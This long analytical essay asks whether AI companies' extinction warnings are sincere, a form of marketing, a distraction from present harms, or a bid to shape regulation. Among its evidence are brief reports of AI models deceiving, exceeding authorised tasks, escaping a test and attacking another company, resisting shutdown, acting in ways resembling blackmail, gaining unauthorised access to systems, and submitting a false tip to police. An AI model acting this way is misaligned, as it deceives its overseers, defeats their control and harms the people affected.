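On 28 July 2026, six weeks before Coxon resigned, 1,134 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI systems that do AI research. The list that day, as copied in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a handful from smaller firms. Coxon and Hubinger both signed. By early August there were 1,324 signatures, according to Willison.

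The signers included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). On the first evening, Andrew Trask estimated the share of staff who had signed by dividing signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi reproduces his estimate in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The last column of the table gives the number of current staff who had signed a statement against building superintelligence the previous October. Those figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025).

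| Company | Signed in July 2026 | Employees on LinkedIn | Share | Signed the October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 6 |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 5 |

These shares are rough estimates because LinkedIn may count contractors and people who have left. OpenAI's share would be nearly 8 percent if it had only about 4,500 employees, the number given in one published source. The 199 signatures in the Google row include people from other parts of Google, so DeepMind's true share is probably lower. Anthropic has the highest share under any of these assumptions, but about nine in ten of its employees did not sign. Some of them may never have seen the letter or may dislike petitions.

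Signing the letter did not commit anyone to being concerned about AI risk. The text refers to a risk that AI will develop "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but it does not mention extinction, and the signatories asked for preparations for a slowdown, not for a slowdown itself. thezvi, who supports the letter and would have gone further, thinks its wording was deliberately ambiguous so that more people would sign. The Decoder points out that the signatories disagree with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which people must coordinate to survive. His colleague Vie McCoy did not favour stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures".

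Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic can't have risked much by signing the letter. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that both companies endorsed it and that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Yet 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared for their careers, and others may simply value their privacy. Anonymous signers could not gain fame or their employer's approval by signing, so their signatures are comparable to answers in an anonymous survey.

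Earlier appeals attracted far fewer people. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic asked for the freedom to criticise their companies over risks, and six of the 13 signed anonymously, according to The Hill. Fifteen staff members at the three main labs signed the October 2025 statement, but none of the labs' leaders did. Nine months later, more than a thousand employees signed the later appeal after chief scientists and a chief executive had signed it.

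Staff may have been waiting for permission, but the difference between the two totals has other possible causes. The 2025 statement made a much more drastic demand than the 2026 letter. AI also improved a great deal in between, and a week before the letter appeared, the public learned that an OpenAI model had escaped a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Comparing the totals can't separate these causes. The 2026 total may overstate staff's conviction, since few signed in 2025, when the demand was harder and no leader had signed.

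Lab employees have shown they will oppose their own companies. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting limits on military AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating for work that Anthropic had turned down, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories accused the government of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Signing that letter was riskier than signing *Pacing the Frontier*, but the letter was not about extinction.

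### What the companies gave up

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused and lost the contract. That loss counts against the idea that the company will say anything for money. But it is weak evidence of concern about AI risk, which is largely separate from objections to those two uses. Someone can object to both and still think that talk of human extinction is silly.

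OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a more relevant example. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September 2026, when the model had been due for release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A delay is expensive when rivals release new models every few months. But customers don't want software that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so a company with no fear of extinction could have made the same decision to protect its reputation. The cost was also limited, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

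Holding back a finished model is also different from not building a stronger one. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. People who think the main danger comes from what companies train, even before release, would consider the decision to train that model more important than a decision to hold back a finished one.

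The leaders have also made promises about their personal fortunes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Unless they have signed contracts with charities or already transferred the shares, this pledge is only a moral commitment. They could change their minds, and the public would not know for years. In 2024, Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a similar promise by very rich people that is not legally binding.

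Even a binding pledge would be better evidence of generosity than of fear, because a founder who thinks AI is safe might still give away a fortune to cure malaria. The pledge makes greed a less likely motive for the warnings, but the founders still have an interest in a high share price, since a more valuable company means more to give away. They also keep control of the company for now, and some people care more about power than money.

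Altman's finances raise the same difficulty. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he owned no equity in OpenAI and had earned $76,001 there in 2024. A founder's stake would have been worth many times more than Kokotajlo's shares. But Altman was already worth $3.1 billion through other investments, including the nuclear fusion company Helion, which could benefit from AI's demand for electricity. Going without the stake therefore changed his life much less than losing $2 million would have changed Kokotajlo's.

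### The people who stayed

For each employee who resigns publicly, as Coxon did, hundreds of worried employees stay without announcing it. If believers ought to quit, the number who stay is a problem for the sincere-belief explanation. Suppose that all 533 of the first Anthropic signers believed AI might well kill everyone, and that each had a 5 percent chance of resigning publicly in a given year (an invented rate). Anthropic would then lose about 27 people a year to public resignations. Nolan writes that the company has largely avoided such rebukes. Either many signers are less worried than Coxon, or believers resign publicly at a rate far below 5 percent a year.

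Believers might have sincere reasons to stay. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear that "less responsible" competitors would take over. A safety researcher may also think the work does more good inside a lab than outside. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the same week Coxon resigned. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. Joining the board gave him status and some power to prevent what he fears, and an outsider can't tell from the appointment which he wanted more.

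Money also keeps people in their jobs. Kokotajlo told Patel that "the incentives actually work". He had been very afraid of lawsuits, more than he later thought he needed to be, and he considers both money and the fear of being sued effective ways for companies to keep people working towards their leaders' vision. His experience suggests that an employee can sincerely believe in the danger and still stay. Staying, like signing a popular letter, is therefore weak evidence of what any one person believes.

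One test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The board answered to the company's charitable mission, not to its investors. Hundreds of employees signed an open letter demanding his return. Many owned shares they expected to sell in a pending deal, which his dismissal put in doubt. Microsoft had offered to hire any who followed him, so threatening to leave was less risky than it looked. Altman came back within days.

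The sale gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back, and the incentive explanation predicts that they would sign the letter. But signing didn't show that they dismissed the risk of extinction. The board had said that Altman was not consistently candid with it, but had not told staff that he was endangering humanity. An employee who feared AI could reasonably have thought that a collapsing OpenAI, with most of its researchers at Microsoft, would be no safer. Employees must also have felt pressure from colleagues, since the few who didn't sign would have been conspicuous.

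Ilya Sutskever's motives are harder to judge. He was OpenAI's chief scientist and reportedly played a key role in removing Altman, having raised existential risk in private as early as 2017. His stake in the company was then worth $4 billion, according to The Logic, about two thousand times the sum that Kokotajlo risked the following year. Sutskever soon changed his mind and signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He had briefly put his fortune at risk, but that is weak evidence of his view of AI if he acted out of distrust of Altman rather than fear for humanity. In 2024 he left to found a company called Safe Superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg later hired away one of its co-founders, Daniel Gross, at a time when Meta was reportedly offering some researchers packages worth billions.

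No frontier lab has stopped developing frontier AI. Critics cite this evidence most often, and the companies answer that stopping alone would achieve nothing. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus for its share sale, reportedly also makes any pacing depend on the rest of the industry. A company gives up nothing by making such a conditional offer until its rivals accept. An executive who doesn't believe the warnings can therefore make the offer expecting rivals to refuse, but a frightened executive who saw no use in pausing alone would make the same offer.

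## Does warning of extinction help AI companies sell, or distract from present harms?

One cynical explanation is that the warnings help frontier labs sell AI. On this account, people who hear that a machine might wipe out humanity infer that it must be very powerful. Customers then expect it to be useful, investors expect it to be profitable, and engineers want to work on something so important.

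Any of these steps could fail. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames. Ford would lose customers, because the risk of fire doesn't make a truck better at towing. AI's danger, however, is supposed to come from the same abilities customers pay for, so it isn't unreasonable to infer power from danger. But the managers of a bank that wants software to answer its customers' emails might be impressed by a machine that could outwit humanity, or they might prefer to keep it away from people's accounts.

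### From GPT-2 to "doom trolling"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose, and released only a small version. The company said it was holding back the full model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers accused OpenAI of using fear to hype its work, and withholding the model brought far more press coverage than a language model usually received at the time.

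In July 2019, months after OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. Microsoft had other reasons to invest, and OpenAI did not yet have a commercial product, which weakens the case that the warning about GPT-2 was part of a sales campaign. The warning was also about people misusing the model, not about extinction. The episode is good evidence that withholding a model attracts attention, but much weaker evidence that the attention brought in money or that OpenAI withheld the model to get it.

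Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, and Seymour applies it to people warning of extinction. Vinsel was mainly criticizing critics of technology, including academics, who he thought took companies' boasts at face value and merely turned the promises into threats, as when opponents of Facebook accepted what it told advertisers about its power over users. This makes the company look powerful and the critic look important, without the two coordinating.

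A warning's effect on sales is poor evidence of the speaker's motive. If Vinsel is right, anyone who calls AI catastrophically dangerous may be helping to sell it. That would include the protesters who stood outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its share sale, and nobody supposes they wanted to raise its share price.

In 2026 Newport, a computer scientist and author of popular books on protecting one's attention from technology, made a much stronger accusation about motive. He coined the term "doom trolling" for the way AI companies publicise the dangers of their own products. He was responding to *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic report about coding agents (AI systems that write software on their own) improving themselves beyond human control. He argues that if the companies believe such warnings, the only moral response is to stop at once and try to stop every other lab, and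 that if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

The argument leaves out people who believe the danger is real and think that stopping on their own would achieve nothing. Newport considers this position a pose, and tells the labs to stop pretending to be the reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology. Some executives may be pretending, but he gives no evidence that all of them are. His point that the publicity is a choice is stronger. A company could sell coding software without mentioning the end of the world, as most software companies do. Sincere belief or a wish for attention could explain why some labs mention it anyway.

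A commenter on Newport's post pointed out that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s also knew their products posed grave risks, and went to great lengths to hide it. Another replied that AI companies could be publicising their products' risks for the same purpose, to raise their value. Climate warming is a side effect of burning oil and doesn't make the oil seem any better, whereas warning that an AI product is dangerous can make it seem more impressive. The history of oil is therefore a poor guide to what a cynical AI company would do.

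After Hubinger's post about extinction, Newport argued in *anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay* that the coding agents millions of developers use every day make mistakes but don't go rogue in any alarming way. He thought Hubinger probably meant agents like those behind that summer's autonomous hacking attacks, which had hacking tools, models without their usual guardrails and few checks on what they did. If so, customers may be paying for an ordinary tool whose reputation comes from a more frightening one. This is the most plausible form of the marketing claim, but it needs evidence that the reputation affects what customers buy.

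### Do the companies with the most to sell warn the most?

In December 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, the journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, collected what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about AI. Musk was the only current leader among them to state explicitly that AI threatened human existence. If extinction warnings helped sell AI in general, the companies making the most money from it should have been issuing such warnings.

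| Company | Main AI-related business in 2024 | What its leader had said |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips for training and running AI | Jensen Huang had never worried about it, and compared AI to a microwave oven |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and software, with a large stake in OpenAI | Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, or arriving fast |
| Meta | Advertising, and AI models it gave away | Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and in 2024 saw no such risk from the next year's work |
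| Amazon | Cloud computing | Andy Jassy promised astonishing benefits to shareholders and left out extinction |
| Apple | Phones and computers | Tim Cook called for regulation when asked about extinction, but didn't answer the question |
| Alphabet | Search, advertising and cloud computing, with Google DeepMind | Sundar Pichai said the downside was that humanity might at some point lose control |

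Nvidia's value rose about eightfold, to $3.4 trillion, in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, while its chief executive compared its technology to a kitchen appliance. Some of the leaders were less consistent than they appear in the table. According to another reader's comment on Lovely's article, Nadella told an interviewer in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But in general, the companies selling the most AI were the ones playing down the danger.

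Huang was still complaining about the warnings in January 2026, when he said on the podcast *No Priors* that talk of the end of the world was scaring people away from investing in AI. He has a lot to lose from any slowdown, so he is not a neutral judge of the danger. But he talks to investors constantly and has good reason to notice what encourages or discourages them.

Two other companies, Meta and Microsoft, changed how they talked about AI risk. In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would pursue "personal superintelligence", and wrote that this would raise new safety concerns and require more care about which models to release openly. Microsoft set up its own superintelligence team that November. Its head, Mustafa Suleyman, said in December that the company would not continue developing a system that might escape its makers' control. By July 2026 Meta's chief scientist had signed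 *Pacing the Frontier*.

A defender of the marketing claim can reply that different businesses need different messages. One of Lovely's readers made this point, citing a 2023 paper on openness in AI by David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker. The paper describes two organisations close to Microsoft that lobbied in seemingly opposite directions, each for a position that suited it. GitHub, which hosts open-source software, wanted exemptions for open-source AI, while OpenAI argued that nobody should openly release models above a certain capability.

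The same reasoning fits much of the table. Nvidia sells chips to everybody, so it loses sales if governments frighten any of its customers into stopping. Meta was giving its models away, and people who think a model could end the world don't want it to be free to download. A company like Anthropic sells little besides its models' abilities, so it has the most to gain if those models seem frighteningly capable. Meta and Microsoft began talking about danger around the time they set out to build superintelligence themselves. That fits too, although their leaders might also have become more worried because the technology had improved.

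This reply defends the marketing claim by limiting it to the few companies that want their AI to look the most advanced. Even then, similar businesses don't always send the same message. The French lab Mistral sells access to its language models, as Anthropic does, but its head, Arthur Mensch, told the *New York Times* in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that he was an atheist. OpenAI sold much the same kind of product in 2024 as in 2026, yet Altman played down extinction in 2024 and his company endorsed the staff letter in 2026. The business model could explain any message if one added enough qualifications, such as that Mistral's models were too weak to frighten anyone or that OpenAI's investors had changed.

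Timing is no better a guide to Amodei's motives, because Anthropic raises money so often that almost anything its chief executive publishes, hopeful or gloomy, will appear close to a sale of shares. Some people who believe he is sincere point out that his hopeful essay *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared in October 2024, when Anthropic was trying to raise money. But in January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to wield it. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion. It raised another $65 billion in May and sold shares to the public in November.

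### What Anthropic told the people buying its shares

The November sale is a better test, because Anthropic had to describe itself to investors in an S-1, a document with legal consequences. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would handle a risk factor as extreme as the end of civilisation. Anthropic published the S-1 on 26 October.

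The famous sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing is more cautious than the headlines about it. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints it in full. Anthropic wrote that people inside the company, along with outside researchers, regulators and others, had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if it lacked appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The company is reporting a conditional concern and gives no probability. The sentence would be accurate even if no founder shared the concern, because Hubinger had publicly raised it seven weeks earlier.

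The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is 69,800 words long, about a third of the document, compared with 15,600 words in Meta's IPO filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400, so length alone doesn't show much about fear of extinction. Many of the pages cover ordinary business risks. For example, Anthropic had committed about $750 billion to computing, while its customers could cut their spending fairly quickly.

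Other passages are more specific about AI. Anthropic disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, though it found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds that Anthropic doubted whether even the whole insurance industry could cover the cost of an AI catastrophe. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. If Mills is right, SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, gave less extreme warnings when it went public in June, although Musk has warned of extinction for over a decade.

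The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the filing, treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He worries about extinction himself and wanted the company to discuss it more. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. If Anthropic meant to impress investors with the danger, it made poor use of the filing.

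Anthropic put the benefits of AI first in the parts of its share sale meant to persuade investors. It opened the filing with faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases, and predicted that AI would change the economy more than electricity or the internet did. In the video for investors, Amodei said that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also said the company had to manage the risks carefully. This emphasis is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the marketing claim, that AI companies attract investors by stressing danger. A subtler version is still possible, because investors had already heard the warnings many times and Amodei didn't need to repeat them.

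The best evidence for a link between danger and sales is what Anthropic told investors about AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz thinks such AI is the core of the company's business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Max Tegmark, who campaigns against the race to superintelligence, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public that such systems could cause human extinction while boasting to investors that they were a "competitive advantage" (his post is reproduced in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"*, 2026). Even if both are right, Anthropic was offering investors the capability, and it could have done that without mentioning extinction.

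### Is safety the selling point?

A company can also make money by being careful rather than dangerous. Businesses want software that does what they ask, and may choose the supplier that seems most worried about things going wrong. Shortly before the filing, The State of AI, a small news site, argued that existential risk had for five years been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart from its competitors. A company would gain equally from this reputation whether its warnings were sincere or cynical.

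Anthropic says on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its legal structure is consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. The statement is a form of advertising, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the legal structure.

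Later in the document, Anthropic described safety as a possible obstacle to its business. It told investors that its success depended largely on having the best models, and that their abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz thinks it understated how much it would give up for safety. That would be odd if the company thought its caution attracted investors, though it may use caution to attract customers while emphasizing growth to shareholders.

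Anthropic also listed its opinions about safety among the risks in its IPO filing. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its public positions and its executives' statements had drawn criticism from influential political figures. Anthropic said it might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, but that it expected to keep speaking out. The month before, Donald Trump had mocked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel".

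These costs were partly real by then. The Pentagon dispute had led the government to tell its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the company warned that other customers might delay or cancel purchases as a result. But that dispute wasn't about extinction, so it isn't evidence of what the extinction warnings cost. Senator Elizabeth Warren did cite the sentence about existential risks when she demanded more scrutiny of the share sale, and Senator Bernie Sanders used the industry's own admissions to argue for a ban on superintelligence. The investor David Sacks, who favours faster AI development, said the sale should wait until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. A company using extinction warnings as marketing would have to weigh these reactions against any extra sales.

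### What the share price can show

In mid-September, with Coxon's resignation still in the news, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* (Primack, 2026) cited several people who said the company would probably still go public that year. *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the company set its price on 18 November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share. The first 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, which *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) calls a record. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June.

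The banks running the sale exercised their option to buy another 147 million shares, raising the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven companies (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers included Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, even though Nvidia's Huang thinks Anthropic's warnings are bad for the industry.

The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell to around $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price. The Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.3 percent that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). A 17 percent gain is close to normal, because banks tend to set the offer price below what buyers would pay. In the finance professor Jay Ritter's data on American IPOs since 1980, the average first-day gain is a little under 20 percent.

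The warnings didn't frighten investors off, but they may not have attracted them either. Nobody knows what price the company would have got without the warnings. Its revenue had grown 45 percent in three months, which is reason enough to buy shares, and many investors treat risk factors as legal boilerplate.

Investors choosing between Anthropic's shares and a government bond can also largely ignore the risk of extinction, however likely they think it is, because it would make everything they might hold worthless. A smaller AI disaster, or a government decision to shut the company down, should worry them more. A high share price therefore doesn't show whether investors believe the warnings. It is even weaker evidence of whether Amodei believes them, because buyers who couldn't tell a sincere warning from a cynical one would respond to both in the same way.

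Economists have better ways of finding out whether an announcement affects a company's value. In an *event study*, they compare the return on a share after the announcement with the return they would have expected from the movement of the whole market:

$$AR_t = R_t-(\alpha+\beta R_{m,t})$$

Here *R* is the share's return on day *t*, *R* with the subscript *m* is the market's return, and α and β describe how the share usually moves with the market. The abnormal return, *AR*, is the part of the share's return that this usual relationship doesn't explain. If a share that normally follows the market exactly fell by 1 percent on a day when the market fell by 2.3 percent, its abnormal return would be 1.3 percent.

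One day's price change is rarely enough to show the effect of a warning. Suppose that a share moves by about 4 percent on a typical day for reasons unrelated to warnings, and that each warning adds 1 percent to its value (both numbers are invented). An economist would need about 60 warnings to distinguish the average effect clearly from the noise. Anthropic's shares had traded for only 11 days by 5 December, too few even to estimate α and β. The first-day gain can't be used either, because the company and its banks set the offer price, rather than trading.

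There may be a way around this for the earlier warnings. Before the sale, people were betting on the company's future value in prediction markets, and Mowshowitz used those markets to estimate that disappointing third-quarter revenue lowered that value by about 4 percent. Someone could check whether the same markets fell in the hours after Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply. A fall would suggest that the two men's statements cost their industry money.

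A survey of buyers could test the first steps of the marketing claim. Researchers could show several hundred people who choose software for companies the same product description, add an extinction warning from the maker's chief executive for a random half of them, and ask everyone how capable the product seemed and whether they would buy it. If the marketing claim is right, the warning should make the product seem more capable and make people more willing to buy it. It might instead make the product seem more capable without making anyone more willing to buy. No such study of extinction warnings seems to exist yet, so both sides are mostly guessing about what customers think.

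### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The warnings could also benefit companies by distracting people from the harm AI is doing now. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made this argument against the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. They had written a well-known paper on the harms of large language models. They said the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. That June, an editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of a future doomsday was drawing attention away from the risks AI already posed.

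The people who say this have interests too. Gebru runs an institute that studies present harms, and researchers in that field compete with AI-safety organisations for money and for the attention of officials. This doesn't make them wrong, and they are well placed to notice when grants or meetings with officials go to others.

The word "distraction" can mean an effect or an intention. Talk of extinction might draw attention away from biased software even if everyone involved is sincere and wishes the campaigners against bias well. An executive might also try to distract the public and fail. Evidence about attention can test whether the effect exists, but establishing intention requires evidence of what somebody planned. The OpenAI founders' emails contain no such plan, but most predate the chatbot harms that the companies would now want people to forget.

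Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't later choose an analysis to suit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about different dangers.

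In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it without reducing their concern about present harms, contrary to the distraction claim. In all the experiments, people were much more worried about immediate risks than about existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi don't seem to have set out to defend the existential story, which they describe as largely speculative.

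The experiments were large enough to make a big distraction effect unlikely. With 1,000 people in each of two groups, a survey will usually detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is a small shift in opinion, but it could miss a smaller one. People also answered soon after reading a few headlines, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. The experiments also took place well before the extinction story reached the audience it had in September 2026.

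A more serious limitation is that survey respondents can be very worried about both deepfakes and extinction, whereas legislators, journalists and funders have to divide limited time, space and money. A legislative committee that holds a hearing on superintelligence can't use the same afternoon to discuss software that screens job applicants. An editor has one front page, and a foundation that gives $10 million to research on controlling AI can't spend it on research into discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public, so legislators, journalists and funders could be distracted even if the public is not.

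Legislation since 2023 doesn't fit a strong version of the claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. In May 2025, after two years of prominent warnings, the United States enacted the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Only two members of the House of Representatives voted against it. The courts weren't distracted either. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had copied from pirate libraries. But nobody can say how many other laws on present harms Congress would have passed without those warnings.

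What happened in Britain looks more like displacement. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. That removed bias, a present harm, from the work of an institute founded amid fears about the most powerful AI. But the institute took on more work on fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms, and the change suited a government that wanted to seem tough on crime and friendly to AI companies, so fear of extinction was at most part of the reason.

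Warnings of extinction can draw attention to present harms. Warren used Anthropic's sentence about humanity to ask what the share sale might do to people's retirement savings. ABC News illustrated its article on the same sentence with a photograph related to a false tip that, according to Philadelphia police, one of the company's models had submitted in a murder investigation. Researchers could test whether such warnings draw more attention to present harms than they divert by counting hearings, articles and grants on extinction and on present harms before and after a sudden burst of extinction coverage. Coxon's resignation would make a good test because neither legislators nor editors knew it was coming.

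## Do AI companies warn of danger so that they can shape the rules?

Even if warnings of danger don't win a company customers, they may frighten a government into passing a law that favors the company, and such a law can be worth more than advertising. The economist George Stigler set out the theory behind this suspicion in 1971, arguing in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually seek regulation and shape it to suit themselves.

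Stigler started from what governments can do and companies can't, such as tax people or forbid them to trade. Companies would like to use that power to win subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. They often succeed because the gains go to a few companies while the cost is spread over many customers. Suppose a rule earns each of five companies $100 million a year and costs each of 100 million customers $5 a year (the figures are invented). The companies gain the same $500 million that the customers lose, but each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any customer would spend an afternoon fighting the rule to save $5.

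One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated American airlines since 1938 without letting any new company onto the main routes. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson uses the same example against AI companies in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026).

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how sincere supporters of a law can help people who profit from it. Baptists in the American South supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked the same laws because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the two groups did not need to meet.

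The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in June 2023, casting chief executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups that strict rules could hurt, so he had money at stake too. The story is also less useful when the same person may both believe in the danger and profit from the rules, because nobody can tell from their support for regulation which motive decided it.

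### Who pays for a safety rule?

A safety rule can hurt small companies more than large ones if complying costs about the same whatever a company's size, as it would if every AI developer had to spend $10 million a year on audits, lawyers and reports.

| Annual revenue | Cost if the rule covers everyone | Cost if companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | Nothing |
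| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without an exemption, the largest company may even gain from the rule. If the rule drives the smallest company out of business, and the largest picks up $20 million of its sales at a 50 percent profit margin, the extra $10 million of profit covers the largest company's whole compliance bill. Any further profit is a net gain. The company could benefit this way even if it sincerely praised the rule as a safety measure.

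The final version of New York's RAISE Act puts its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California's SB 53 sets a similar threshold. Under such an exemption, the small rival pays nothing and stays in business, so the largest company loses $10 million without eliminating a competitor. The burden is heaviest for companies just above the threshold. A developer just below it has a reason to put off growing, which could help the largest companies a little, but far less than a 20 percent charge on every newcomer would.

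Compliance is also cheap compared with building a leading model. A company that can raise a billion dollars for one training run can afford $10 million for auditors. A licence requirement is a more serious obstacle, because officials can take months to grant a licence or refuse it. If large labs warn of danger to keep rivals out, we would expect them to ask for licensing and oppose exemptions for small companies.

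Companies can also shape rules by weakening them. A lab that wants weak rules would likely oppose strict bills or propose milder ones in their place. Evidence that labs do this doesn't support the theory that they exaggerate the danger to get strict rules.

### What the companies did when legislators proposed rules

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and a voluntary code published in 2025 helps makers of general-purpose models comply with it. California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed the milder SB 53, which mostly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. *Pre-emption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

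| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category, later signed the code | Signed the code | Wanted the duties to fall on companies that use the models, later signed the code with reservations | Refused to sign the code |
| SB 1047 | Opposed | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed | Opposed |
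| SB 53 | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Endorsed | Did not endorse; trade groups that represent it opposed | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step |
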